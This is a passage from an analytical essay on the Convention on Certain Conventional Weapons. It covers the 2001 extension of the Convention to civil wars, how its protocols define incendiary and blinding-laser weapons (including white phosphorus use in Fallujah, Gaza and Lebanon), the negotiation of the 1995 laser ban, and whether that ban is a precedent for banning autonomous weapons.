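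The conference records contain no single explanation for why the conference chose the American route. Much of the text already existed, which probably helped. Israel had asked for the same language as in Amended Protocol II, the mines protocol, and paragraphs 2 to 6 of the new Article 1 repeat it almost word for word. Delegates therefore did not have to renegotiate clauses that had been hard to agree on in 1996.

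The ICRC eventually supported the amendment. Its fear of reopening the treaty had some basis, since South Africa used the occasion to propose two more articles, on consultations and compliance. That proposal did not get consensus, and the treaty's other ten articles did not change.

### What the amended article provides

The conference adopted the new Article 1 by consensus on 21 December 2001. Paragraph 1 keeps the original 1980 scope. Paragraph 2 adds the internal wars covered by common Article 3, but excludes "riots, isolated and sporadic acts of violence" and similar disturbances, because these are not armed conflicts. This means the rules do not cover a week of rioting, but they do cover months of fighting between an army and an organised rebel force, even if the rebels hold no territory. As Kaye and Solomon pointed out, the Convention can therefore apply to an internal war that falls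 below the threshold of Additional Protocol II of 1977.

The paragraph sets no minimum number of deaths or days of fighting, and it names no one to decide when disturbances have become a war. A government that denies it is fighting a war can still deny that the rules apply.

When an internal armed conflict takes place on the territory of a party to the Convention, paragraph 3 requires "each party to the conflict" to apply the prohibitions and restrictions, including an armed group that has not signed the Convention. Unlike a national liberation movement under Article 7(4), the group is bound without first undertaking to apply the rules. Paragraph 3 also provides no way for the group to formally accept the rules, and a commander who had no part in making them may see little reason to follow them. The ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, nevertheless thought the extension would show armed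 opposition groups that some standards apply to all forces in all conflicts.

Three paragraphs then deal with the old fears about sovereignty:

- Paragraph 4 preserves the government's responsibility to keep or restore law and order and to defend the state's unity and territory "by all legitimate means".
- Paragraph 5 bars other states from using the Convention as a justification for intervening in the conflict.
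- Under paragraph 6, applying the rules to an armed group does not change the group's legal status or that of any disputed territory. Captured rebels thus gain no immunity from prosecution.

On the last day, delegations argued over the word "legitimate". Three months after the attacks of 11 September, Russia declared that humanitarian law should not prevent states from taking legitimate measures against violence, including the suppression of terrorism. Kaye and Solomon saw nothing objectionable in this if Russia meant violence that falls short of armed conflict, but many delegations took it as an attempt to exempt certain internal wars from the amendment. Sweden answered that measures are legitimate only if they comply with humanitarian law, the UN Charter and other international rules. Mexico added that fighting terrorism could never justify departing from these obligations. The United States,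 Belgium, the Netherlands and the ICRC read the word the same way, so the narrower reading has good support, although the text does not spell it out.

Paragraph 7 settled the one real dispute about how far the extension should go. Sweden, Argentina and the ICRC wanted it to cover all future protocols as well as the existing ones. South Africa, Mexico and Australia wanted the same, unless a new protocol provided otherwise. China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and Cuba did not want it to apply automatically to future protocols, and China argued that this could make them harder to adopt. The United States was flexible, because a later conference could decide the scope of any new protocol.

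Under the compromise, any protocol adopted after 1 January 2002 "may apply, exclude or modify" the wider scope. The only one adopted since then is Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war, and its first article expressly adopts the wider scope. The compromise has therefore not narrowed any protocol's scope so far, but it leaves the scope of each new protocol open to negotiation.

### Who has accepted it

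Before the conference adopted the text, Russia warned against some states keeping the existing version while a few others moved to an amended one. The Convention's rules made this split almost unavoidable. The conference president, Les Luck of Australia, confirmed on the last day that the amendment would bind only the states that accepted it. The parties could only express the wish that all states would respect the wider scope in the meantime.

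Canada was the first state to accept the amendment, in July 2002. Norway became the twentieth in November 2003, and the amendment took effect six months later, on 18 May 2004. The United Nations' official record of acceptances, *Amendement à l'article premier de la Convention sur l'interdiction ou la limitation*, lists 90 parties, so 38 of the Convention's 128 parties have not accepted the amendment. Only four states have accepted it since the end of 2017, most recently Trinidad and Tobago in July 2024. *Amendment to Article I of the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, shows no later acceptance.

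The same protocol can therefore have a different reach for two states that have both accepted it:

| Protocol the state has accepted | In a civil war, if it accepted the amendment | In a civil war, if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| I (fragments) | Applies | Does not apply |
| III (incendiaries) | Applies | Does not apply |
| IV (blinding lasers) | Applies | Does not apply |
| Amended II (mines) | Applies | Applies |
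| V (explosive remnants) | Applies | Applies |

Amended Protocol II has 107 parties, so at least seventeen states have accepted the wider scope for mines but not for the Convention as a whole.

The figure of 90 may slightly understate how many states the amendment binds. Saudi Arabia, for example, attended the 2001 conference as an observer and joined the Convention in 2007, but it is not on the list. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule for states that join a treaty after an amendment, it may have accepted the wider scope simply by joining.

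Most of the major military powers have accepted the amendment: the United Kingdom and France in 2002, China in 2003, India in 2005 and Russia in 2007. The United States, which had proposed it, did not accept it until January 2009. Israel and Pakistan are the most notable states that have not accepted it. Both have accepted Amended Protocol II, so the Convention's rules on mines bind them in an internal war. Pakistan is also a party to the protocol on incendiaries, but for Pakistan that protocol still applies only to the kinds of conflict the Convention covered in 1980.

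Pakistan told the conference that it favoured widening the scope, and Israel was ready to examine the idea. Both asked that the extension not apply automatically to future protocols, and they got this in paragraph 7. Neither has accepted the extension, which fits Sandoz's complaint about governments that win concessions and then fail to ratify. But China, India and Russia asked for the same concession and accepted the extension, so the compromise may well have been worth making.

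## Weapons defined by what they were designed to do

Even if a state has accepted a protocol and its war falls within the Convention's scope, the protocol applies only to weapons that fit the definition in its text. The Convention's protocols variously define weapons by what they were designed to do, by their effect on people, by a technical property and by how soldiers use them.

| Definition by | Example | What settles a dispute |
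|---|---|---|
| Design purpose | Protocol III: weapons "primarily designed" to burn | The makers' intention |
| Effect | Protocol I: weapons that injure mainly by fragments X-rays cannot detect | The wounds |
| Technical property | Amended Protocol II: at most one in 1,000 of certain mines may still work after 120 days | A test of the weapon |
| Manner of use | Amended Protocol II: mines placed without a military target | What the soldiers did |

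The choice of definition matters most for equipment with more than one purpose. Suppose an artillery shell makes smoke by burning a chemical that also burns anyone it lands on. The shell would count as a smoke shell if weapons were defined by design, but as an incendiary if they were defined by effect. A technical definition could include it by naming the chemical, while a definition by use would depend on where the gunners aimed it.

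### The operative words

Protocol I bans weapons "the primary effect of which is to injure" by fragments that X-rays cannot detect. The ban covers a bomb packed with glass, whatever its maker calls it. It does not cover a plastic-cased mine that kills by blast, even if surgeons find plastic in the survivors, because the plastic is not the mine's main way of wounding. Medical evidence or weapons tests could settle most such cases. Even so, the State Department's assurance to the Senate about plastic parts depended on what the parts were designed to do.

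The United Nations text of Protocol III defines an incendiary weapon as one "primarily designed to set fire to objects or to cause burn injury to persons". The flame or heat must come from a chemical reaction of a substance delivered on the target. Napalm bombs and flamethrowers clearly qualify, and the barrels of flammable material that South Sudan's air force dropped in Upper Nile state in March 2025 almost certainly do too. Those attacks killed at least 58 people, according to the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Incendiary Weapons* (2025). The test works well for crude weapons like these because they have no other plausible purpose. A laser built to set people on fire does not qualify because it delivers no burning substance, as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *An Amendment and Three Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention* (2008) pointed out when the United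 States was preparing to accept the protocol.

Protocol IV, adopted in 1995 before any army had used blinding lasers in war, forbids using or transferring any laser weapon "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness", even if that is only one of its purposes in combat. The ban protects "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses or contact lenses.

The words "one of" make this definition wider than Protocol III's in one respect. A rangefinder with a second setting designed to blind soldiers is illegal to use, even if its main job is measuring distance. Protocol III doesn't cover a shell designed mainly to make smoke and partly to burn people, because burning is not its primary purpose.

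### Two gaps in the rules on fire

Article 1 of Protocol III excludes "munitions which may have incidental incendiary effects", and gives flares, tracers, smoke and signalling systems as examples. It also excludes munitions that combine fire with blast, fragments or armour penetration, unless their makers specifically designed the fire to burn people. Some exclusion was necessary, since almost any explosive can start a fire. But the wording also leaves out multipurpose munitions that reliably burn people, as Human Rights Watch's *Myths and Realities About Incendiary Weapons* (2018) argued.

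The other gap concerns delivery. Article 2 prohibits all attacks on civilians with incendiary weapons. For a military target inside a concentration of civilians, such as a town or a column of refugees, the rule depends on how the weapon arrives:

- An air force may never attack the target with air-delivered incendiaries.
- Ground forces may attack it with incendiaries if it is "clearly separated" from the civilians and they take all feasible precautions to confine the fire to it and to minimise harm to civilians.

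When France accepted the protocol in 2002, it declared that a physical barrier could count as clear separation between a military target and civilians. On that reading, a rocket crew that took enough care could lawfully set fire to a walled barracks in the middle of a town, but a pilot could not, even with a more accurate weapon. France also rejected any suggestion that incendiaries dropped from aircraft are more likely to hit indiscriminately than others, according to the declaration in Verdragenbank's *Protocol inzake het verbod of de beperking van het gebruik van brandwapens*.

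Norwegian People's Aid's *Incendiary Weapons* traces the distinction between air-delivered and other incendiary weapons to the use of napalm in Vietnam. The distinction made some sense when bombers caused the worst fires, but incendiary weapons fired from guns burn people just as badly. Small drones make it even odder. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic reported that in November 2024 a Russian drone dropped two improvised incendiary weapons on ambulances parked at a cancer hospital in Kherson, Ukraine. The protocol does not define "air-delivered", but weapons dropped by such a drone seem to qualify. The ban on attacking civilian objects would apply in any case.

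### White phosphorus

White phosphorus ignites on contact with oxygen, burns at about 815°C and produces dense white smoke for about seven minutes. Armies use it for smokescreens, illumination and target marking. *Uncontrolled Burn*, a September 2026 report by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, says that burns can reach the bone and that particles left in a wound can reignite when doctors remove the bandages. A shell bursting in the air scatters burning felt wedges over an area 125 to 250 metres across.

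Armies have also used white phosphorus to drive people out of buildings and trenches into the open, where gunfire or high explosive can kill them. American artillery did this to insurgents in Fallujah, Iraq, in November 2004. Soldiers who had fought there described the tactic in an army journal the following spring. In November 2005, after official denials, the Pentagon confirmed that troops had fired white phosphorus at enemy fighters. The gunners wanted the fire as well as the smoke, but a design test classifies a shell by what it was designed to do, regardless of why it was fired.

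Israel used white phosphorus extensively in Gaza during the 2008–09 war. On 4 January 2009, three artillery shells hit the home of the Abu Halima family and killed five of them. A sixth, aged 21, died of her burns almost three months later. In another attack, shells burst over the Gaza City headquarters of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. They injured three people and started fires that destroyed $3.7 million worth of medical supplies.

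A UN fact-finding mission led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone called the use of white phosphorus in civilian areas "reckless" and found that no military advantage justified it. The mission accepted that international law did not ban the substance, but recommended that governments seriously consider banning its use for smokescreens, one of the purposes that exempt it from Protocol III.

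Israeli forces used white phosphorus again in Gaza and Lebanon after October 2023. By June 2024 Human Rights Watch had verified its use in at least 17 municipalities in southern Lebanon, including at least five where it landed on the roofs of homes. On 3 March 2026 Israeli artillery fired at least two more white phosphorus munitions over houses in the town of Yohmor. Ahmad Baydoun, a researcher at the Delft University of Technology, used photographs and video to verify 22 further incidents between March and May 2026, involving 33 munitions. Human Rights Watch considers bursting these shells over populated areas indiscriminate, and therefore illegal under general humanitarian law regardless of what Protocol III provides.

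The organisation is right that the definition excludes these munitions. But a better definition would not have bound either army in Fallujah or Gaza, because the United States did not accept Protocol III until 2009 and Israel has never accepted it. The wording matters more for later American operations. The US-led coalition reportedly used white phosphorus in Iraq and Syria in 2017, after the United States had accepted both the protocol and the extension to internal wars.

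The Pentagon told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that there were "no circumstances" in which Protocol III regulated white phosphorus used against a military target. That would include firing it to burn enemy soldiers. The text supports this reading, since Article 1 classifies a munition by its design. The drafting history supports it too, because the negotiators knew the dangers of white phosphorus when they left it out. Burn specialists had warned the ICRC's expert meetings in the 1970s that burns from napalm and white phosphorus were generally deeper and more dangerous than others, and some states voiced concern about the exclusion of white phosphorus.

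### The American reservation

The United States registered a reservation with the United Nations when it accepted Protocol III. It kept the right to use incendiary weapons against military targets among civilians where "it is judged" that they would cause fewer casualties "and/or less collateral damage" than other weapons. The reservation covers even incendiary weapons dropped from aircraft, which the protocol forbids in such places without exception.

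The White House's *Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention* (1997) explained the reasoning with a hypothetical store of biological weapons. Intense heat could destroy the agents, while explosives might spread them over the surrounding population. The Senate committee added that some flammable military targets are easier to destroy with fire.

The final text is looser than the 1997 draft, which required both fewer casualties and less collateral damage. It accepts either one, though it adds a promise to take all feasible precautions. The reservation also leaves the judgement to the United States. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Incendiary-Weapons Policy Rebuffed* reports a separate US statement that those responsible could be judged only on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

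The British disarmament group Article 36 reports in *The CCW should review Protocol III to better protect civilians* that seventeen parties registered concerns about the US reservation to Protocol III. Cyprus, for example, told the United Nations that the reservation was incompatible with the protocol's object and purpose, but did not try to stop the treaty from applying between the two countries. Docherty (2011), in *Statement on CCW Protocol III on Incendiary Weapons and the US Reservation*, warned the parties that the reservation, if valid, would create an exception to the ban on air-dropped incendiaries in civilian areas. The Convention has no court to decide whether the reservation is valid.

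The biological weapons example is a serious one, since an absolute rule could lead to civilian deaths there. But the reservation is much broader, covering any target for which a commander expects incendiary weapons to do less harm than other weapons. It is also hard to reconcile with the American position on white phosphorus, because the United States used expected results to justify the reservation but insisted on classifying white phosphorus by its design.

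### Attempts to reopen the protocol

In 2010, the parties discussed incendiary weapons for the first time since adopting Protocol III thirty years earlier, because of the attacks in Gaza. They made the protocol a separate agenda item at their annual meetings in 2017 and 2018, but Russia then blocked renewal of the item. At the 2021 Review Conference, Ireland proposed only informal consultations on implementing the protocol and attracting more members. That proposal also failed, largely because of Russian opposition.

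Incendiary weapons then disappeared even from the parties' reports. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* recorded that Russia objected to observers participating in the 2023 annual meeting, and that the outcome document contained no language on incendiary weapons. Ten states, including Austria, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines, proposed consultations in 2024, and Russia blocked those too. Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that Russia would confirm the rules of procedure that year only if the meeting restricted observers.

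The 2025 meeting dealt only with procedure. Human Rights Watch urged the Review Conference of November 2026 to set aside time for the protocol's definitions. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia blocked that conference's agenda on the opening day, and delegates spent the final days on autonomous weapons.

At least 27 parties called for dedicated discussions of the protocol between 2021 and 2025, but only about ten urged strengthening it. Russia has blocked the discussions, so nobody has tested how much support an amendment would have, though the American view of white phosphorus suggests that Russia would not be the only opponent. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic now want to take the subject to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote.

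Defenders of the current text reply that the law is adequate and that states need only join and comply with it. Human Rights Watch lists this claim as a myth. The point about joining has some merit, since Israel has not joined.

### Lasers that blind by accident

Armies use lasers to measure distances, guide weapons and communicate, and many of these lasers can damage an eye. Article 3 of Protocol IV exempts from the ban blinding that is an incidental or collateral effect of legitimate military use, including use against optical equipment. Article 2 requires parties to take all feasible precautions to avoid causing permanent blindness with any laser system, including by training their forces.

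Suppose a tank crew uses a laser rangefinder to measure the distance to an enemy vehicle, and the beam permanently blinds a soldier standing beside it. The rangefinder is lawful, and so is the accidental blinding if the crew took feasible precautions. If the crew had deliberately aimed at the soldier's eyes, the rangefinder would still not meet the definition of a banned weapon, but the crew would have broken its duty to take precautions.

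The terms "permanent blindness" and "unenhanced vision" narrow the ban further. Article 4 defines permanent blindness as irreversible loss of sight, with vision worse than 20/200 measured using both eyes. A person with 20/200 vision must stand 20 feet from a sign to read what someone with normal sight can read from 200 feet. A soldier who loses one eye and sees well with the other is not blind under this article. A laser designed only to injure people looking through binoculars would fall outside the ban, because binoculars enhance vision.

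Dazzlers are lasers that blind people temporarily. American troops used them at checkpoints in Iraq to warn approaching drivers, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee considered them lawful because their makers had not specifically designed them to cause permanent blindness. A dazzler may well save lives when the alternative is shooting at a driver who has not noticed the checkpoint. But a beam that dazzles someone a mile away may permanently blind someone much closer, so the harm it does depends on where the operator points it.

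The design test cannot separate these two uses, so the duty of precaution has to. Protocol III has no equivalent duty for white phosphorus, because its precautions apply only to weapons that meet its definition of an incendiary. Protocol IV is better structured in this respect because, although its ban is at least as narrow, its duty of precaution covers the equipment that the ban leaves out.

### Why states define weapons by design

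The main argument for a design test is that it spares useful equipment. A smokescreen can hide troops from enemy fire, and the White House argued that lasers reduce harm to civilians by making weapons more discriminate. The Senate committee explained that negotiators chose "specifically designed" because virtually any laser can injure an eye in some circumstances, and a wider ban would have exposed soldiers to liability for using ordinary equipment. A design test is also practical, because a government can check a weapon's design before buying it, whereas the weapon's effects depend on wind, distance and who is nearby.

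Narrow definitions also make agreement easier. The committee noted that the text of Protocol IV was based on a Pentagon policy statement, and that the American military already complied with both protocols in practice. The laser ban therefore required little change from a major power, though this does not prove that a wider ban would have failed.

One objection to defining weapons by their design purpose is that the maker's stated intention decides whether a weapon is covered. A government usually pays for a weapon, writes its specifications and keeps the design papers secret, so it can describe the weapon's purpose in whatever way the treaty allows. Engineers can find some evidence of the real purpose by examining a captured shell or measuring a laser's power and wavelength. If a laser had no use except blinding people, a government would find it hard to deny that purpose. Equipment with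 several real purposes is much harder to classify from the outside, and the same problem affects attempts to define dangerous AI.

The words "primarily" and "specifically" make a weapon definition easier to evade. Amended Protocol II defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be set off by a person. A government can argue that a mine meant mainly for vehicles falls outside this definition, even if a passer-by can set it off. The Ottawa Treaty omitted "primarily" from its definition.

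### The same cases judged by effect

Panama told the 2021 Review Conference that the definition "should focus on the effects that these weapons have on people", whatever their purpose. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic recommends the same approach, and also recommends dropping the distinction between air and ground delivery. The table uses the simplest version of this approach, which covers any weapon that burns people or permanently blinds them when used.

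| Case | Present definition | Definition by effect |
|---|---|---|
| Napalm dropped on troops | Inside | Inside |
| White phosphorus burst over homes | Outside | Inside |
| White phosphorus fired into an occupied trench | Outside | Inside |
| Explosive bomb that starts a fire and burns people | Outside | Inside |
| Rangefinder that accidentally blinds a soldier | Outside | Inside |
| Dazzler that blinds for a few seconds | Outside | Outside |
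| Dazzler that permanently blinds at close range | Outside | Inside |

A definition based only on a weapon's effects would cover white phosphorus, but it would also classify ordinary bombs as incendiaries and laser rangefinders as blinding weapons, which no army would accept. Using the "primary effect" test from Protocol I would exclude the bombs, but it might also exclude white phosphorus shells, since a government could argue that their primary effect is smoke.

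A more promising test is whether the weapon regularly causes the harm when it works as intended. This would cover white phosphorus shells, which make smoke by burning and so burn anyone the phosphorus lands on, but not rangefinders, which normally work without hurting anyone. Negotiators would still have to agree on how regularly the harm must occur. Dazzlers would remain difficult because the injury depends on distance, and a limit on their power or minimum range would probably suit them better.

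Even a good definition based on effects would not fully solve the problem of white phosphorus, because Article 2 of Protocol III restricts only attacks made with incendiary weapons. A commander who fires phosphorus shells to create a smokescreen over a town can deny using them in an attack. The shells in the Gaza and Lebanon cases also came largely from artillery, so the weaker rule for ground-launched weapons would apply. The protocol would also need a rule on use, such as a ban on bursting these munitions over populated areas for any purpose, which would still let armies use them for smoke in open country.

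## The ban on blinding lasers before they were used in war

Protocol IV, on blinding lasers, is the usual modern example of a pre-emptive ban, which states agree on before anyone has used the weapon in war. When the protocol took effect in 1998, the ICRC called it the first of its kind since the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 (statement reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force*, 1998).

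That claim leaves out the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, which banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. The American law professor Watts (2015) pointed out in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* that armies had made no significant use of chemical weapons by then. They used gas on a huge scale in the First World War, so pre-emptive bans have failed badly at least once.

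### What the ban came before

States agreed on Protocol IV after blinding lasers had been developed but before they were used in battle. Mathews noted that several countries had apparently developed lasers that could blind people, and that some of these weapons had gone into production. In 1995, Human Rights Watch counted ten active or dormant programmes in the United States alone. It reported that the American military sent two systems, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War but did not use them. Britain had fitted a "Laser Dazzle Sight" to warships in the early 1980s and later withdrew it.

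Human Rights Watch later wrote that nobody had ever produced blinding lasers. This is hard to reconcile with Mathews's account unless the claim covers only lasers designed to blind permanently. The British government, for instance, told Parliament in January 1995 that it had no plans for such a weapon and had tested lasers only for temporary dazzle.

Even the claim that nobody had used these lasers in battle is a little uncertain. Ratnasabapathy (1995), in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, reported that an American soldier in the Kuwaiti desert in 1991 was looking through a rangefinder when he saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker and instantly went blind. The ICRC described him as one of the first known victims of a blinding laser weapon. But an ordinary military laser can cause the same injury, and the report does not identify the device in the bunker.

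### From science fiction to an arms fair

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, the political scientists Rosert and Sauer (2020) recount that governments in the 1970s treated lasers as future weapons, less urgent than napalm.

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland tried again, asking an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. The fullest account of what followed is *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), by an ICRC lawyer who took part. A few states interested in the weapons opposed the resolution, and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. The conference only appealed to governments to take care when developing new weapons.

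The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 on the technology, the medical effects, the psychological effects of sudden blindness, and the law. The experts at the last meeting, who included 37 officials from 22 countries, disagreed about whether existing law forbade blinding soldiers with lasers. But the vast majority wanted a specific rule and thought a new protocol to the Convention was the most sensible way to make one.

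They had no conference at which to propose it until France requested one in 1993, and France and its supporters wanted that conference to deal with landmines. Sweden had to press hard for wording that allowed any other subject. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a laser protocol at the preparatory talks. Only the United States opposed having a protocol at all. Its military lawyers had concluded that deliberately blinding enemy soldiers was legal.

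Events then moved quickly:

- In spring 1995, the Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in South-East Asia. Its leaflet said that one major use was "to injure or dizzy the eyes of an enemy combatant".
- The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, a device mounted on an M16 rifle. Its stated purpose was to jam optical equipment, but it could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away.
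- In May, Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes, which led the Pentagon to begin a high-level study of its policy.
- On 31 July, 51 senators and members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense, William Perry, in support of a ban.
- On 1 September, Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently and supported negotiations to ban their use.

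The Review Conference opened in Vienna just over three weeks later.

### What the negotiators kept and dropped

The German ambassador, Hoffmann, chaired the laser talks and set aside only four half-day sessions for them, because mines were the main business. Doswald-Beck's account shows how the main proposals fared:

| Proposal | Support | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on using lasers to blind as a method of warfare | Most states would have accepted it | Replaced by a ban on lasers designed to blind and a duty of precaution |
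| Ban on production | Ten states for, four against | Dropped |
| Ban on transfer | Austria and most other delegations | Adopted |
| Application in peacetime as well as in war | Austria and several others | Dropped |
| Duty to consult about compliance | Austria and India | Dropped for lack of time |

Delegates disagreed about what "specifically designed" meant. The Americans said it covered a laser even if blinding was only one of its functions. The French took it to mean designed exclusively to blind, and the British preferred "primarily". The ICRC urged the delegates to write the American meaning into the text, and they did.

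The rule on misusing other lasers was harder to settle. Britain and the United States worried that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder could face war crimes charges. Germany replied that the concern should be for the potential victims. It then suggested banning only orders to blind, which China considered too weak because a soldier could act on his own initiative. On 3 October a small group of states settled the matter by placing the duty of precaution on governments instead of individual soldiers.

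Opponents of a ban on production argued that it would need verification, meaning ways for others to check compliance, and that there was no time to negotiate this. Protocol IV therefore bans use and transfer but not production or possession. The parties also declared that they recognised the need for a "total prohibition", but the declaration created no further duty.

The rush also left civil wars outside the protocol. Delegates had agreed to cover them and meant to copy the wording from the revised mines protocol, but the mines talks broke down and left nothing to copy. Protocol IV therefore kept the Convention's old scope until states accepted the amendment of 2001.

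On 5 October 1995, the Pentagon ordered the Army to stop the rifle-mounted system, and the conference adopted the protocol on 13 October. Doswald-Beck saw signs that Norinco had also withdrawn its laser from the market. Hungary was the twentieth state to ratify the protocol, according to the Acronym Institute, and it took effect on 30 July 1998.

### Why the ban succeeded

The conference worked by consensus, so the United States could have blocked the protocol. Any good explanation for the ban therefore has to include why the United States reversed its position in the summer of 1995.

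The low military value of blinding lasers helps to explain why the United States could accept a ban, but it does not explain the timing. Watts argued that a laser can hit only what its user can see, so it reaches no targets that other direct-fire weapons cannot. Incendiaries, in contrast, can reach soldiers inside fortifications, and states have kept the right to use them against troops. But it is easy to call a weapon dispensable after armies have given it up, and the US Army had hoped for approval of full-scale production as late as June 1995.

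The injury was also unusually frightening. Doctors could not repair it, and the ICRC's experts expected sudden blindness to cause severe depression. In September 1994 the ICRC published a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Watts thought the lack of treatment probably made the ban easier to accept. Yet burns from napalm are also horrific, and states had refused to protect soldiers from them. Doswald-Beck found that many officials doubted there was any limit to the harm an army could inflict on soldiers during combat. Some asked whether it was better to blind a man than to kill him, and the protocol does not ban lasers that kill people.

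Fear for one's own soldiers fits the timing better. The ICRC warned that blinding lasers would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and participants at its 1991 meeting had estimated that rich countries would keep their lead for at most 20 or 30 years. Norinco's leaflet suggested that the lead had already gone. In explaining why it had cancelled its own system, the Pentagon cited "an opportunity to stop a proliferation of a new and dangerous weapon". Officials may have preferred this public justification to admitting that Congress had pushed them, but it is still the most direct evidence of their reasoning.

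The narrow definition meant that the United States gave up little by reversing its position. Perry's announcement called lasers "absolutely vital" to the American military, and the protocol did not restrict rangefinders, target designators or weapons against optical sensors. Fifteen states complained that the text was weaker than they had wanted. Of all the explanations, the narrow definition comes closest to being necessary, because Britain, France and the United States all objected to the broader draft and any of them could have stopped it.

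Campaigning also seems to have mattered, although the laser campaign was small and, according to Rosert and Sauer, less concerted than those against landmines and autonomous weapons. The ICRC mostly supplied governments with expertise instead of shaming them in public. Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer, credited the Human Rights Watch report, press comment and the ICRC's own contacts with prompting the Pentagon's study. She might have overrated the campaigners' influence, but the order of events supports her claim.

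Attention to landmines both helped and hurt the laser ban. Many governments did not want lasers to distract them from mines, and the protocol lost its provision on compliance because time was short. But the conference was held because of mines. The European Parliament, the Organization of African Unity and the Inter-Parliamentary Union all endorsed a laser ban in resolutions that also dealt with mines. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) noted that the conference had two main tasks and completed only the one on lasers. Delegates about to go home without an agreement on mines had a reason to want one on lasers.

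### Whether anyone has broken it

As of 2010, Sandoz knew of no use of blinding laser weapons. In November 2015, the American legal scholar Crootof wrote in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that no signatory had ever violated the ban and no state had ever used the weapons in armed conflict. These statements give the protocol a good record for its first two decades, but they do not cover the years since.

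A breach would be hard to prove in any case, since a blinded soldier could be the accidental victim of a lawful rangefinder.

It is also unclear how much of the restraint is due to the ban. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015) suggested that the stigma may have influenced even states outside the protocol, which in July 2015 included Egypt, Iran, Syria and both Koreas. That is possible, but if blinding lasers offer as little advantage as Watts thought, most armies would have left them alone anyway.

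### A precedent for banning autonomous weapons?

*Precedent for Preemption* was a memorandum to the Convention's delegates, written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. It presented the laser ban as a model for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The argument depends on four premises:

1. States can ban a weapon before anyone uses it.
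2. Autonomous weapons raise the same kinds of concern as blinding lasers did.
3. A ban can leave useful related technology alone.
4. The states that matter will accept such a ban, and it will work.

Protocol IV shows that states can ban a weapon before it is used in war. Whether they could still do this for fully autonomous weapons depends on what counts as fully autonomous. Human Rights Watch said in 2015 that such weapons did not exist yet. Crootof replied that autonomous weapons were already in development and in use. Rosert and Sauer gave the example of the Harpy, a munition that circles over an area, then picks and attacks its target without human intervention. If the Harpy counts as fully autonomous, a ban can no longer be pre-emptive in the way the laser ban was.

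The concerns about blinding lasers and autonomous weapons overlap. In 1995 the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, warned that terrorists might get blinding lasers, and campaigners now say the same about autonomous weapons. Sweden argued in 1994 that general principles were not enough to settle whether a new weapon was legal, a common argument today for new rules on autonomy. Human Rights Watch also found parallels in the appeals to public conscience and the threat to civilians.

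But campaigners against lasers could point to one specific and terrible wound, whereas autonomous weapons can carry almost any munition and so cause no characteristic injury. Rosert and Sauer added that autonomous weapons do not necessarily violate the law of war, and that better technology might make them at least as accurate as remotely controlled weapons. Human Rights Watch accepted that the legal problems differ, because blinding lasers threatened soldiers with superfluous injury, while the main worry about autonomous weapons is that they will fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

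It is much harder to ban autonomous weapons than blinding lasers without restricting related technology. A blinding laser is a distinct object, whereas autonomy, according to Rosert and Sauer, is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and its degree can vary from one task to the next. An autonomous weapon may also look the same as a remotely operated one. Human Rights Watch proposed prohibiting research only on technology that could be used solely for fully autonomous weapons, or that its makers explicitly intended for them. This would protect self-driving cars, but a government could still develop most of the software for autonomous weapons by saying it was for something else.

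The greatest difficulty is persuading the military powers to agree. Crootof combined factors from her own historical study and from Watts into twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. For example, it helps if the weapon is ineffective, if armies have alternatives and have not yet adopted it, and if others can identify violations. Many of the twelve conditions favoured the laser ban, but only one, an active civil society campaign, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Crootof considered autonomous weapons uniquely effective where people could not survive or react fast enough.

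Human Rights Watch had anticipated part of this objection. It conceded that blinding lasers "would not have been a groundbreaking addition to warfare" and that autonomous weapons might revolutionise it, but argued that this made a ban more pressing. Crootof answered that the memorandum did not address how the difference would affect states' willingness to give the weapons up. Crootof is right about this. A weapon's potential to change war may strengthen the case for banning it, but it also increases what an army would lose by agreeing to a ban.

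Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, also thought states were unlikely to agree soon to a treaty specifically on these weapons. Watts stressed uncertainty about how effective the weapons would be, whereas Crootof took their effectiveness as given. Either belief gives a government a reason to avoid committing to a treaty. The forecast has been right so far, since the Convention's parties have adopted no binding rules on autonomous weapons.

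Lists of this kind have limits because they are based on the same few past cases that they explain. Landmines were cheap, familiar and already in arsenals all over the world, yet most states eventually banned them. The United States, Russia and China did not join that ban, however, so the example gives little reason to expect them to join a treaty on frontier AI.

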